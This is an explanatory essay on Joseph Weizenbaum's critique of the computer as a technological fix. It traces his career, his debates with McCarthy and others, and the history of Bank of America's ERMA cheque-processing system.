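# Joseph Weizenbaum's critique of the computer as a technological fix

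## Who was Joseph Weizenbaum, and what is a technological fix?

Joseph Weizenbaum (1923–2008) was a German-American computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In 1966 he published ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations by matching and rearranging the user's words, and which is now famous as the first chatbot. From the early 1970s he was one of his field's best-known critics. Part of his criticism was that computers served as technological fixes, meaning devices or techniques that relieve a social problem without changing the behaviour or institutions that cause it. He argued that computers had let banks avoid a reorganisation they might otherwise have needed, and that they let schools appear to be acting without anyone asking why they were failing.

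### From programmer to critic

Weizenbaum was born in Berlin on 8 January 1923 to Jewish parents and emigrated to the United States with his family in 1936. According to the Kreisky Forum (2019), a Viennese institution for political debate, he began studying at Wayne University in Detroit in 1941 and left a year later to serve as a meteorologist in the US Army Air Corps. He earned his two degrees after the war, in 1948 and 1950 according to the IEEE Computer Society's *Joseph Weizenbaum*, and helped build a digital computer at the university. From 1955 to 1963 he worked for General Electric, on the team that developed the first computer system dedicated to banking.

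Weizenbaum came to MIT in 1963 as a visiting associate professor and had tenure within four years. During this period he wrote ELIZA, a program whose best-known version imitated a psychotherapist. He was disturbed that people confided in it and that some psychiatrists thought it was the beginning of automated therapy.

This shock probably does not fully explain why Weizenbaum became a critic, though that is the usual story, which Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World’s First Chatbot Dedicated His Life* tells at length. When a student journalist asked him when his doubts began, in ben-Aaron's *Weizenbaum examines computers and society* (1985), he did not mention ELIZA. He dated the change to about ten years after he arrived at MIT and attributed it to politics, citing the civil rights movement, the Vietnam War, and what he knew of German academics under Hitler.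 He said that because he was born in Germany, he could not sit by while his own university behaved in the same way. The historian Zachary Loeb, in a 2021 study of Weizenbaum's letters, finds earlier signs of unease. At a RAND Corporation symposium in 1965, the year before he published ELIZA, Weizenbaum was already telling colleagues that computers were potentially dangerous instruments and that the people who built them had to learn to say "I will not do this".

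Weizenbaum's 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason* made his break with his colleagues public. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, called the book "moralistic and incoherent". Weizenbaum retired from MIT in 1988 and moved back to Germany in 1996, where he had a larger audience than in America. He died in March 2008, aged 85.

Weizenbaum was not against computers themselves. He told Der Spiegel (1987) that he was writing his next warning against them on a word processor, and admitted that he missed his personal computer while it was being repaired. In *Against the Power of Computers and the Destruction of Reason*, an essay for the centenary of Weizenbaum's birth, Fuchs-Kittowski writes that Weizenbaum saw himself as a critic of society, not of computers. This fits the arguments below, in which the fault nearly always lies with the people and institutions that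 turn to computers.

### The texts

Weizenbaum never wrote a book about technological fixes. What he thought about them has to come from six texts, spread over fifteen years:

- *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (1972), an article in the journal *Science*, argues that the indirect effects of computers matter more than the direct ones, above all their effect on the questions people ask. Weizenbaum later said that the title was the wrong way round and should have been about society's influence on the computer.
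- *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), his main work, argues that there are tasks computers ought not to do, whether or not they can. Bruce Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum’s Computer Power and Human Reason*, called it a book about the immorality of giving computers work that only humans should do. Buchanan was no outsider: he had helped to build Dendral, a chemistry program that Weizenbaum had praised in 1972.
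- "Once More—A Computer Revolution" (1978), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, ends with five questions about computing that Weizenbaum thought almost nobody asked, among them who benefits from technological progress and who its victims are. It also contains a forecast that failed. As Jimmy Miller points out in a short review, Weizenbaum was almost certain that the home computer would never be as common as the television set.
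- The 1985 interview with ben-Aaron appeared in MIT's student newspaper, *The Tech*. It covers schools, banks and the military.
- "Not Without Us" (1986), which German readers know as *Ohne uns geht‘s nicht weiter*, is an appeal to the people who design military technology to stop taking part.
- The 1987 debate in Der Spiegel set Weizenbaum against Klaus Haefner, a German computer scientist who was far more hopeful about a computerised society. Under Haefner's questioning, Weizenbaum conceded that one of his favourite formulas was too simple.

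The 1985 interview is the most important source on the technological fix, although it consists of spoken answers to a student's questions and the bank case takes up only a few sentences. The 1972 article is more careful, but it does not cover the banks or the schools.

### Weinberg's idea

Alvin Weinberg, a nuclear reactor designer and the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, brought the phrase "technological fix" into use in two lectures in 1966. He was enthusiastic about such fixes, and later recalled coining the phrase for "technical inventions that could help resolve predominantly social problems". Johnston traces its history in *The Technological Fix as Social Cure-All* (2018).

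Weinberg considered engineering simpler than social engineering. Changing what millions of people do takes years of persuasion or law and may fail anyway, while a new device only needs to work and reach its users. So he asked whether engineers could bypass some social problems altogether. A good fix would either remove the problem without requiring anyone to change their attitudes, or alter it enough to make it easier to solve. In private, he was blunter, telling Harvey Brooks, a dean at Harvard, that the "neat trick" was to convert social problems into technological ones.

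One of Weinberg's examples was road deaths. Following the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader, he held that safer cars might reduce deaths faster than any attempt to change how people drive. He also proposed free air conditioners in response to the unrest in American cities in the late 1960s, to calm people by keeping them cool. Both proposals fit his definition, but the first is more convincing. A safer car directly reduces the harm, since the same bad driver in the same crash is less likely to kill someone. An air conditioner may make a riot less likely on a hot night, but it does nothing about whatever people were angry about.

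The idea of a technological fix is older than the phrase. Johnston finds it in the speeches of Howard Scott, who led an American movement that wanted engineers to take over much of the work of politicians. From 1921 onwards, Scott's standard story was about passengers who kept falling from the crowded outside platforms of streetcars. Laws, policing and public education did not stop the falls, which ended only when engineers built cars without platforms.

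Weinberg made a serious case for technological fixes and admitted that they had limits. He thought their chief merit was that nobody has to change, which is what Weizenbaum held against them.

Weizenbaum used the phrase critically at both ends of the period. The *Science* article opens with a caricature of the standard essay on computers and society. Such an essay praises the computer, concedes some dangers, such as the loss of privacy to large data banks or unemployment from automation, and then shows these dangers to be "capable of being alleviated by sophisticated technological fixes". It ends with a request for more money for computer research. Here the fix is a remedy for harm that computers have done, and Weizenbaum is mocking the people who caused the harm for also selling the remedy.

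By 1985 Weizenbaum was using the term "technological fix" more broadly. Talking to ben-Aaron about failing schools, he said that one should keep asking why they fail and then change the facts that account for it, "as opposed to papering them over by introducing some technological fix". Here the computer itself is the fix, and the problem it covers up has nothing to do with computers. This broader use is the one that sets him against Weinberg, though he does not mention Weinberg in either text.

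### Instrumental reason and Lewis Mumford

Weizenbaum's theory of why such fixes attract people centers on instrumental reason, which is reasoning about the best means to an end without asking whether the end is good. The term comes from the German philosopher Max Horkheimer, one of several social critics Weizenbaum drew on in *Computer Power and Human Reason*.

One of Weizenbaum's examples, recorded in the University of St Andrews' notes on his book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, comes from the Vietnam War. A group of scientists wanted to stop the carpet bombing. They did not think that a moral objection would be enough, so they proposed the widespread use of landmines instead. They may have compared the means competently, but their proposal left the purpose of the bombing unchanged and helped to supply another way of pursuing it.

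Weizenbaum accepted instrumental reasoning, or reasoning about means, which is most of what a programmer does. In his last chapter, "Against the imperialism of instrumental reason", he objected that people had let it take over questions that need another kind of reasoning. The book's subtitle, *From Judgment to Calculation*, names both kinds. Judgment is choosing in the light of values and experience, and calculation is following rules that a machine could carry out. People who treat the end as settled have only the means left to discuss, which makes them receptive to an engineer who offers a device as a technological fix.

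Many of these ideas were common among critics of technology, as Weizenbaum acknowledged. Of these critics, Lewis Mumford (1895–1990), an American writer on cities and machines, influenced him most. Mumford's late books describe the "myth of the machine", his term for the faith that science and technology will solve all human problems. They also describe the "Megamachine", a vast social organisation in which people serve as parts. He thought the computer was central to it.

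Weizenbaum already cites Mumford's "Myth of the Machine" in the *Science* article, where he writes that we have "abdicated to technology the very duty to formulate questions". The earliest letter that Loeb quotes dates from August 1972, a few months after the article, so Weizenbaum seems to have read Mumford's books before the two became friends. The letters then trace the writing of *Computer Power and Human Reason*. Mumford read the whole manuscript, and Weizenbaum credited him with the reason for publishing it, which was that a scientist might be heard when he said things "that humanists have been shouting for ages".

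Defending Mumford also gave Weizenbaum practice in a particular argument. At a conference in 1976, the historian Melvin Kranzberg attacked the "enemies of technology" and named Mumford among them. Weizenbaum defended Mumford there and afterwards wrote to him that Kranzberg was cheating in how he assigned credit and blame. Kranzberg credited technology itself with everything good that had come of it and blamed everything bad on human weakness, so no evidence could ever count against a machine.

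Loeb concludes that Weizenbaum belongs in a community of critics and was not a lone prophet. The letters support this, but Mumford's side of the correspondence has not survived, so what he told Weizenbaum is known only from an admirer's replies and acknowledgements. Weizenbaum also did more than repeat what Mumford taught him. Mumford wrote about the computer as an outsider, whereas Weizenbaum had built a banking system and a chatbot and drew his best examples from his own work.

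### The critique in four claims

Weizenbaum's critique, as found in the 1972 article and the 1985 interview, consists of four claims, though he never set them out as a numbered argument. One claim could be true of a case even if another is false. For instance, a bank might use a computer to avoid a reorganisation while everyone still knows exactly who is responsible for what the bank does.

1. The tool sets the question. People start from the instrument and ask what it could be good for, when they should start from what they want to achieve. In 1985 Weizenbaum called the computer "a solution looking for a problem". He had given the reason why this matters in 1972: "Whoever dictates the questions in large part determines the answers."

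2. The fix relieves pressure for change. An institution in difficulty may have to reorganise itself, which Weizenbaum called a social invention. If a machine arrives in time, it can carry on as before, and those who hold power in it keep that power. In this sense he called the computer a "conservative force", with no reference to any party or ideology.

3. Responsibility disappears. When officials act on the output of a system that no single person understands, nobody has made the decision and nobody can be asked to defend it. Weizenbaum's examples in 1972 were military, and his verdict was that responsibility had "altogether evaporated".

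4. The cause remains. A school system can buy computers and point to them as proof that it is doing something, while the poverty that sends children to school hungry goes on. Behind this lies a claim about motives, the avoidance claim: having a fix makes people less likely to confront the causes of a problem, because the causes are ugly and the device is comfortable. Weizenbaum believed it of individuals as well as institutions. In a remark that The Tech's *Joseph Weizenbaum*, an obituary, quotes from an interview, he said that man relies on technology to escape the burden of acting as an independent agent, and that it "helps him avoid the task of giving meaning to his life".

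## How can a tool decide which questions people ask?

Weizenbaum's first claim was that people who own or admire a powerful instrument come to ask only the questions it can help answer. He argued this at length in the 1972 *Science* article and returned to it in 1985 with a joke about bicyclists. The article moves among linguistics, psychoanalysis and the Pentagon, and the reader has to pick out the steps of his argument.

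### The argument of 1972

Weizenbaum starts with the microscope. He says most people in the seventeenth century saw disease as a punishment from God, and bleeding a patient was partly a penance. Then the microscope let people see microorganisms, which helped lead to the germ theory of disease and to questions about illness that would have made no sense before. He thought this change might have been impossible without the microscope, though he did not think the microscope alone caused it.

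Weizenbaum expected the computer to work in a similar way, through metaphor. People who write programs get used to seeing the world as information processing. He counted this as a genuine metaphor because people could use it both to ask new questions about a wide range of things and to judge the answers. Someone who thinks of the mind as an information processor will ask what its program is, and will be inclined to accept a program that runs as the answer. Weizenbaum warned against this. The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and his colleagues had published a computer model of paranoia, and Weizenbaum objected that a program that behaves like a paranoid patient explains nothing about paranoia unless it is based on a defensible theory.

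Weizenbaum accepted the metaphor as one way of seeing the world among many, but he objected when it worked so well that "lazy minds" used it to explain everything. His main example was Herbert Simon, one of the most senior American computer scientists, who had written that a man, "viewed as a behaving system, is quite simple", and that most of the apparent complexity of his behaviour comes from his surroundings. Once people accept this as the issue, Weizenbaum wrote, they start to argue about what computers can or cannot do "in principle". He thought a person could reject the question from the start and ask instead what has become of people who can picture themselves this way.

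Weizenbaum wrote that sensible people correctly see that large data banks and computer networks threaten them, but let technology formulate the question. A simple man might ask, "Do we need these things?" The technological question is instead "what electronic wizardry will make them safe?" Similarly, "will it work?" replaces the simple man's question, "is it good?"

"Technology asks" is shorthand for a question asked by an engineer, a supplier or an official with a budget. The wording matters because it affects the range of answers, or in Weizenbaum's phrase the "degrees of freedom" that people have in deciding. Engineers can disagree fiercely about the many ways to make a data bank safe, but all of those ways include a data bank. Whoever sets the question can therefore largely determine the answer without arguing for it.

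Weizenbaum said that tools decide "in large part" which questions people ask. People can still reject a question, and the article ends by urging them to. He thought most of the harm computers might do depended more on the properties people attributed to them than on what the machines could actually do. He called the idea that technology decides for itself a dream from which people must awaken.

All this is weak evidence. The microscope is an analogy, Simon is one writer, and Weizenbaum made up the simple man. He gives no example of an official whom computers kept from asking whether a data bank was necessary.

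### Why the bicycles?

In 1985, ben-Aaron asked Weizenbaum what role the computer should have in education, and he answered with a Russian joke. Two people are standing in a Moscow breadline after another failed harvest. One says that it is all the fault of the Jews and the bicyclists. "Why the bicyclists?" asks the other, and the first replies, "Why the Jews?" The other person is so used to hearing Jews blamed that only blaming the bicyclists seems absurd. Weizenbaum said that if the question had been about the role of computers and bicycles in education, everyone would likewise want to know why bicycles were included, but nobody would wonder about the computers.

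Weizenbaum called the computer a solution looking for a problem. He said people came to MIT from medicine, law and education, convinced that such a wonderful instrument must solve something for them, and asked the computer scientists to tell them what. In 1972, the technologists had seemed to be pressing their questions on everybody else. In this later account, people from other fields bring the question themselves, which is easier to believe because nobody has to be tricked.

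Weizenbaum recommended asking in the opposite order. For education, one would first ask what it is supposed to accomplish, then which of those aims matter most, and then which problems are most urgent. Only then might somebody say, "Here is a problem for which the computer seems to be well-suited." He included "perhaps" in this last step because the search may end without any use for a computer.

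This order would be too strict as a rule for all inquiry, as his example of the microscope shows. He said that nobody in the seventeenth century could have foreseen how the microscope would change people's picture of themselves, so nobody could have justified it by that purpose. Some of its best uses came later. Weizenbaum seems to have allowed for this. He told ben-Aaron that researchers should certainly go on working on computer-aided education, but that schools should not use whole generations of children as experimental subjects. The order therefore makes most sense as a rule for institutions that are about to spend money and involve people who cannot easily refuse, rather than for laboratories trying out a new instrument to see what it can do.

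### Data banks in both orders

Weizenbaum mentioned data banks in a few lines and moved on. To see what difference the order makes, suppose that a welfare office keeps paper files on the people who claim benefits, and a supplier offers to merge them with tax and employment records in one large data bank. (The case is invented, and the working-out is an extension of his argument.)

If the officials begin with the tool, they treat privacy as a defect in an otherwise attractive plan. They ask which safeguards would fix it, and they hear about passwords, logs of who has looked at which file, and penalties for snooping. These may all be good measures. Once everyone is satisfied with them, the office goes ahead without anyone having had to say what the merged records are for.

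If they begin with the purpose, they first have to say what the office should accomplish, for instance to pay people what the law entitles them to. Then they have to choose between conflicting aims, such as paying quickly and catching every false claim. Next they look for the most urgent problem. Perhaps claimants wait for weeks because there are too few clerks, in which case the data bank would not help. Or perhaps the office often pays the wrong amount because it does not know what people earn, in which case a link to one item in the tax record might be enough. The office may still accept the computer after asking in this order, but the supplier now has to show that the data bank serves the purpose, whereas before it only had to show that the data bank was safe.

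A case from the period fits Weizenbaum's description, though not perfectly. In April 1976 Computers and People (1976), a magazine that was reprinting the introduction to his book, also carried a news item by Carol Sussman of the US National Bureau of Standards. The Privacy Act of 1974, which had just come into effect, required federal agencies to give reasonable protection to the personal data they held. The Bureau had presented a computer model to help them compare the costs of different safeguards for a given system of records. An agency using the model would be asking nearly the same question as the one about electronic wizardry, but with cost included.

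Yet the model could also show what an agency would save by cutting back or abolishing its data collections, and Sussman remarked that "information not collected about an individual cannot be misused". Agencies could therefore still ask the simple man's question, but as a question about their budgets. An agency that reasoned only this way might drop a file because it was expensive to protect and keep an equally needless one because it was cheap. Congress had made the agencies ask about privacy in the first place, which is also awkward for Weizenbaum, because it shows that a legislature could still question the people who ran the machines.

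### Judgment, calculation and the lamppost

The office can calculate what the safeguards cost, and anyone who follows the rules correctly will reach the same figure. Deciding whether quick payment matters more than catching every false claim takes judgment. More data may inform the choice, but somebody still has to decide what the office owes to whom. Weizenbaum wrote that we "can count" but are forgetting "how to say what is worth counting and why". In the introduction that Computers and People reprinted, he blamed people's confusion of calculation with judgment on a belief they had drawn from the success of science, that being rational is the same as being logical. People who accept this see a human dilemma as an apparent contradiction that enough cold logic will clear up.

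Weizenbaum gave two political examples. One was war, which had become a problem for professional problem-solvers. He quoted the political philosopher Hannah Arendt, who wrote that the Pentagon's policymakers calculated with "an utterly irrational confidence in the calculability of reality". The other was conflict at home. People had come to treat confrontations between races, or between a government and the governed, as failures of communication that experts could repair with the latest information-handling techniques. This is a good example of a tool determining which question people ask, perhaps better than the data banks. If two groups want things that they cannot both have, clearer communication will only help them see that they disagree. An official who asks how to improve communication has already assumed that they do not really disagree.

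Opponents of a policy can also adopt the question behind it, as in Weizenbaum's story of scientists who opposed the carpet bombing in Vietnam and proposed landmines as an alternative. The scientists addressed what else might work, a question the military would have recognised. University of St Andrews notes on the book tell the story in a few lines, without names or a date, so it is safer to treat it as an illustration of his reasoning than as established history. In the scientists' defence, if they were right that nobody would listen to a moral objection, and believed that mines would kill fewer people than bombs, then they did exercise judgment about what was possible in a bad situation. To condemn them, one would have to show that an open refusal had a better chance of working, or that they had a duty to refuse whatever the chances.

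Weizenbaum's best-known image for this narrowing of view comes from an old joke he told in a Partisan Review essay (1975). A policeman finds a drunk on his knees under a lamppost, looking for his keys. The drunk says he lost them over in the dark but is looking here because the light is better. Weizenbaum applied the joke to science, though not to mock it. He wrote that science has to simplify and that it is useless to blame it for that, because one can find things only where there is light, and sometimes one even finds a new lamp. He asked scientists to remember the darkness outside the circle of light.

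Weizenbaum again criticised Simon, who had taken the hypothesis that ants are simple creatures whose paths look complicated because the ground is, and replaced "ant" with "man". As Weizenbaum (1975) quotes him, Simon supported this with experiments on solving number puzzles, memorising, short-term memory and similar tasks. Weizenbaum pointed out that one might also study people in grief or during a profound religious experience, where a simple account is less likely to hold. But such cases do not suit the methods of the psychological laboratory, so he concluded in Partisan Review that there was "no chance whatever" that Simon or his colleagues would ever find their hypothesis false.

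The point about the choice of evidence is fair, but "no chance whatever" is unfair, because a hypothesis about how people solve puzzles can fail when tested on puzzles, and Simon was open about where his evidence came from. The joke also doesn't fit the first claim very well. The drunk still knows what he has lost and where, whereas Weizenbaum worried about people who have relied on a tool for so long that they no longer remember what they were looking for.

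### Five questions from 1978

Weizenbaum's *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* essay ends with examples of what he thought was missing, questions that "are almost never asked" about new developments in computing. *On the one hand the computer makes it possible in principle*, a blog post, reproduces all five. Shortened and partly reworded, they are:

- Who benefits from our much-advertised technological progress, and who are its victims?
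- Where should people in general, and scientists and engineers in particular, set limits to the use of computers in human affairs?
- How does the computer affect human dignity and the way people see themselves, beyond its effect on economies and on the capacity for war?
- What irreversible forces does our worship of high technology bring into play?
- Will our children be able to live with the world that we are now constructing?

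None of these questions has a yes-or-no answer that one could look up, and only the one about who gains and who loses seems like something a research project might settle. The last two are so broad that it is hard to say what would count as a good answer. The first two are more useful to a planning committee, which could ask them about any system before buying it.

Weizenbaum had himself given evidence against the claim that these questions were almost never asked. Two years earlier, in the introduction to his book, he had listed Mumford, Arendt and four other writers who had expressed grave concern about the unfettered march of science and technology, and he said that such conversations had been going on for a long time and had lately intensified. The Privacy Act was also an attempt to set limits. So his complaint holds only in a narrower form, that people asked these questions in books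 and sometimes in legislatures, but seldom in the meetings where an institution decided whether to buy a system. That is plausible, but he offered no evidence for it.

### McCarthy's challenge

If judgment is something other than calculation, one can ask what knowledge it provides and how. John McCarthy pressed this question in his hostile review of *Computer Power and Human Reason*. He read the book as claiming that science had led people to a wrong view of life and that science was not even the main source of knowledge. *A Response to John McCarthy* (Weizenbaum, 1976) reports his challenge as "Show me a way to knowledge besides science!"

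Weizenbaum replied that McCarthy had misread him, and that there was no correct view of life for science to lead anyone away from. He said the book's main point, so far as it had one, was that "no single way of seeing the world" was enough to understand it. He applied this to religion and political dogma as much as to science or the computer metaphor, and argued that any of them gives an impoverished picture when people accept it as the only legitimate one. His example was a surgeon, who has to see the patient as an object to be able to cut. He thought the surgeon should still hold on to the perception of a whole person, but that many no longer did after years of practice.

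Weizenbaum also took up the challenge directly. He asked whether McCarthy knew from science that his children were biologically his own, how many of the truly important actions of McCarthy's adult life had rested mainly on anything he had validated by science, and whether the ancients had known nothing reliably.

The question about the children is a poor choice. McCarthy presumably believed they were his because he trusted his wife and his memory, but paternity is a biological fact, and most people would believe a good biological test if it contradicted that trust. The question about important actions is better. Someone deciding whether to marry, or whether to take a job in weapons research, can use all the scientific facts and will still have to decide what to care about.

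Weizenbaum had a stronger reply in the introduction to his book, which Computers and People had reprinted that same month. He wrote that scientists themselves rely on judgment, because nearly every accepted theory faces some contrary evidence, and somebody has to decide whether to treat it as an error, as unimportant or as fatal to the theory. If he is right, McCarthy's demand for an alternative to science is misplaced, since judgment is already part of science. Weizenbaum did not show that judgment is also a separate way of finding out facts, and his argument does not imply it.

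Weizenbaum saw that he and McCarthy were partly arguing about different things, and he ended, "No wonder we talk past one another." His claim about questions depends on very little of what they disputed. He can leave every factual matter to science, as long as McCarthy grants that facts alone do not settle what is worth doing. McCarthy seems to have granted this, since by Weizenbaum's account he had observed that computers should not do a task that should not be done at all. Nobody can identify such tasks by asking whether a machine could do them.

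### Does the claim need a view of human nature?

Weizenbaum usually made his argument about questions alongside a much larger one about what people are. Buchanan reduced the larger argument to two premises and a conclusion. The first premise is that it is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons. The second is that computers can never fully understand human problems, because some human experience cannot be put into any language. The conclusion is that it is wrong to give computers tasks that require understanding of, and empathy for, human problems. Both premises are open to dispute, and Buchanan disputed the first by citing voting, where it is desirable to treat everyone as an anonymous entity.

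The argument about questions needs neither premise. A reader who is convinced that the brain is a "meat machine", a colleague's phrase that Weizenbaum quoted with distaste, can still see that asking how to make a data bank safe leaves out whether to build it. Weizenbaum came close to saying so. In the text reprinted by Computers and People, he wrote that even if computers could imitate people in every respect, which he denied, it would still be urgent to examine what they meant for people's place in the world. He criticised the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an ally against the view of man as machine, for limiting his case to what computers can and cannot do, which was the question his opponents had posed.

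Weizenbaum's view of human nature affected how much damage he thought the metaphor did. "How does one insult a machine?" he asked in 1972, meaning that people who regard themselves as mechanisms have given up the idea of themselves as autonomous beings with values of their own. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg did not believe that this had the political consequences Weizenbaum feared. In a review for the *New York Times*, Lederberg (1976) wrote that the most savage tyrannies he could find, including Nazism, had never doubted that human beings had a special vital force, but had held that one people or creed had more than its share of it. Both men relied only on impressions of history, but Lederberg's examples are evidence against a simple link between a mechanical view of man and cruelty.

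Lederberg also complained that it was difficult to discuss policy with someone who categorically rejected instrumental reason in human affairs. This is unfair to the order of inquiry Weizenbaum described in 1985, which ends with a discussion of means, but it is fairer to the book. Ian Angus, a Canadian social theorist who admired the book, raised a related difficulty in *Wisdom and Machines* (1979). He found that Weizenbaum had described calculation and its defects at length but had said almost nothing about what judgment consists of, so a reader who turned away from technique had only "an empty faith in an undefined other" to turn to. Angus also noted that Weizenbaum traced the excessive regard for computers to human decisions without explaining why people made them.

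The missing account of judgment matters most where Weizenbaum wanted to stop research. Writing about recombinant DNA, he asked why the obligation not to treat life as an object should have to be explained. Buchanan called this anti-rationalism, and asked how the public and its legislators could make informed decisions if scientists gave no reasons for halting or continuing their work. Buchanan was right, and Weizenbaum should have agreed, because a scientist who closes a question by appealing to his conscience also decides what other people may discuss. The order of inquiry from 1985 avoids this as long as people state their aims and priorities openly, so that others can object before anyone brings up the computer.

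## Did the computer save institutions that would otherwise have had to change?

Weizenbaum thought that American institutions had a good occasion to reconsider their purpose after the Second World War, when their workload was growing faster than their staff could handle. In his account, buying computers let them avoid doing so. This part of his critique is historical, so it is easier to check than his claims about questions and metaphors.

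### "Just in time"

Managers and engineers liked to say that the computer had arrived just in time. Without it, they said, banks could not have found enough clerks, stock exchanges kept trading, or armed forces supplied troops worldwide. Weizenbaum mocked this claim in 1972, writing that the standard essay on computers often credits them with preventing the collapse of the social order. He later gave a fuller answer in the first chapter of *Computer Power and Human Reason*, which appears in Portuguese as *Computadores, Ferramentas, e Razão Humana* (Weizenbaum, 1991).

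Weizenbaum's answer starts with the Second World War, when the United States coordinated much of its industry, supplied huge armies overseas and built the atomic bomb, all without digital computers. He thought managing the bomb project was about as hard as managing the Apollo moon programme, which most people believed nobody could have run without computers. In a footnote he added that if good computers had existed in the 1940s, the bomb's engineers would have sworn that they, too, could not have managed without computers. This is a fair warning against taking such testimony at face value. The wartime example proves less about banks, because a government at war can draft people and spend what it likes, while a bank has to find clerks who will work for what it pays.

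Weizenbaum then asked what happens when an organisation reaches its limit. He borrowed an explanation from Jay Forrester, who had proposed computers to the US Navy as automatic combat centres in 1947. Forrester later wrote that people in a military organisation could not pass information to each other fast enough for modern air combat, and that this had created the incentive to computerise. Weizenbaum pictured bank clerks in the same position, working through ever larger piles of cheques in the middle of the night to meet the legal deadline for clearing them. But an organisation that is too slow can change the task, give it up, or reorganise itself instead of speeding up the work with a machine.

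Weizenbaum's own examples of what might have happened without the computer vary in quality. The US Air Force built SAGE, a computerised air-defence network covering the continent. Weizenbaum suggested that the difficulty of air defence could have led people to invent new organisations for helping nations with different interests to live together. It seems unlikely that an air force unable to intercept bombers would have become such an organisation. He was more convincing about what followed SAGE, when American planners assumed that the other side had a similar system, designed weapons to defeat it, and then assumed that the other side had those weapons too.

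Weizenbaum agreed that the computer had come just in time, and asked, "But in time for what?" His answer, quoted in Stalder's *Computers as conservative technologies* (1999), was that it came in time to save social and political structures "very nearly intact, indeed, to entrench and stabilize" them, when people might otherwise have radically renovated them or let them totter. He said the same of Japan and Germany, without details. He concluded that there had been no computer revolution, if a revolution is measured by how deeply it changes society.

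In his book, Weizenbaum argued that an institution without computers might have reformed itself or might have tottered. When he repeated the argument in a 1985 interview with ben-Aaron, he said the banks "might have had to decentralize" or regionalise, but no longer mentioned that they might have got worse. He also grew more certain as he spoke, and ended by saying that the computer had made it unnecessary "to change the system in any way".

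### Indispensable once installed

Weizenbaum did not think that anyone could now switch the computers off. He expected great confusion, and possibly chaos, if they all suddenly disappeared. *Eliza's World* (Carr, 2008) quotes his argument that a computer becomes indispensable to any structure once people have built it in so thoroughly that they cannot remove it without wrecking the whole. He called this "virtually a tautology", but useful as a reminder that bringing in computers "may constitute an irreversible commitment". A bank that has dismissed its bookkeepers and multiplied its accounts cannot go back to handwritten ledgers, but this does not show that it had no alternative before it bought the computer.

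Kevin Kelly, an editor at Wired magazine, replied to Carr by replacing "computer" with "printing" throughout the passage, which read just as well. Kelly concluded that a technology can be pervasive, indispensable and irreversible without being a reason to worry, and that, judging by the history of printing, it may be a reason to celebrate.

Kelly was right that irreversibility alone does not make a commitment bad, but his substitution fails on the "just in time" passage. Few people would say that Europe's rulers and churches used printing to keep their institutions nearly intact. Weizenbaum therefore needed separate evidence that computers had preserved institutions, and the institution he knew best from the inside was a bank.

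### Bank of America and ERMA

American banks were struggling to process a growing number of cheques. Medley's *A Plump Automatic Bookkeeper*, part of a history of payments from the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, reports that Americans had 27 million cheque accounts in 1939 and 47 million in 1952. The number of cheques they wrote each year rose from 3.5 billion to 8 billion in that time, and reached 14.5 billion in 1960. Clerks did most of the processing by hand. Quinn and Roberds (2008), in a history of the cheque for the Atlanta Fed, report that clerks sorted and tallied a cheque an average of six times if it passed between banks. Most of these clerks were women aged 18 to 24, many of whom soon left to start families. Many banks closed at two in the afternoon so that staff could catch up.

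Bank of America had branches all over California and was opening about 23,000 new cheque accounts a month. In 1950 it asked the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a nearby laboratory, for help. The bank filed its accounts alphabetically, so clerks had to keep rearranging the files as customers came and went. SRI's engineers first proposed giving each account a number. They then printed a line of numbers on each cheque in magnetic ink, which both people and machines could read. In 1955 they showed reporters a 25-ton prototype called ERMA, for Electronic Recording Machine-Accounting.

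General Electric won the contract to manufacture ERMA. The $30 million order covered 36 systems for 2 million accounts, according to General Electric's *ERMA*, a talk by one of its sales managers. Spicer's *ERMA Can Do It!* (2023) explains that the company found SRI's design obsolete and started again with transistors. ERMA went into operation on 14 September 1959, according to SRI's *75 Years of Innovation*. It could post about 33,000 accounts an hour, compared with about 245 for a skilled bookkeeper. Time's *Banking* reported that nine operators could now keep the books for 50,000 accounts, which had taken 50 people. By 1966, twelve regional ERMA centres served all but 21 of the bank's 900 branches and handled more than 750 million cheques a year.

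The Tech introduced Weizenbaum in 1985 as the designer of this system, but he claimed only to have helped. He told the computing historian Lee (1994), in an interview in *GE Computer Department Reunion*, that he had answered an advertisement in about 1956 and taken charge of the programming. He invented the machine's instruction set, the basic operations from which all programs are built, and put a sorting routine into the hardware because the bank would need it so often. He gave most of the credit for the overall design to a colleague, Jay Levinthal, who knew when the cheques would arrive and what had to happen to them. Weizenbaum had doubted that anyone could build a machine to sort crumpled cheques of different sizes, but it processed one that General Electric's president had crumpled, stepped on and put back in the pile.

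ben-Aaron asked him whether he had worried about the social effects at the time. "Not in the slightest," he said, because the technical problems were hard and solving them was "a whale of a lot of fun". This candour makes him a good witness to the engineering. He is a weaker witness to what the bank's directors would have done without ERMA, since by his own account he was not thinking about such things.

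### What could the banks have done instead?

Weizenbaum never described the decentralised or regional banking he had in mind. In one sense American banking was already decentralised. Laws restricted where banks could open branches, so 80 percent of cheques had to travel from one bank to another, according to Quinn and Roberds. Splitting the banks up further would probably have made the paperwork worse.

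Bank of America was the exception, and Weizenbaum's argument fits it better. Pantelidou, in *ERMA*, calls it the only bank that practised state-wide branching, and finds that the workload from this network had effectively stopped it from growing. The ERMA machine replaced 2,500 of its bookkeepers and allowed it to expand again, with 238 new branches. It also made customer information available throughout the bank, whereas previously a local banker had known the customers personally. Without the machine, the bank might have had to stop growing and leave room for others. In that sense computers did help to preserve, or even increase, the power of a large institution, as Weizenbaum said.

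The computers did change the bank, though. It moved its bookkeeping from the branches to regional centres. This was a kind of regionalisation, but it took knowledge away from local staff.

A plan for regional processing also existed outside the bank. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, would process cheques at centres in cities where it had no office. Medley dates the first proposal to 1954, but the centres did not open until 1972. The 18-year delay would make sense if computers had removed the urgency, though Medley does not explain it. The centres also did not spread power more widely once they opened. Member banks could use them free of charge, and smaller local clearing houses that could not compete began to close.

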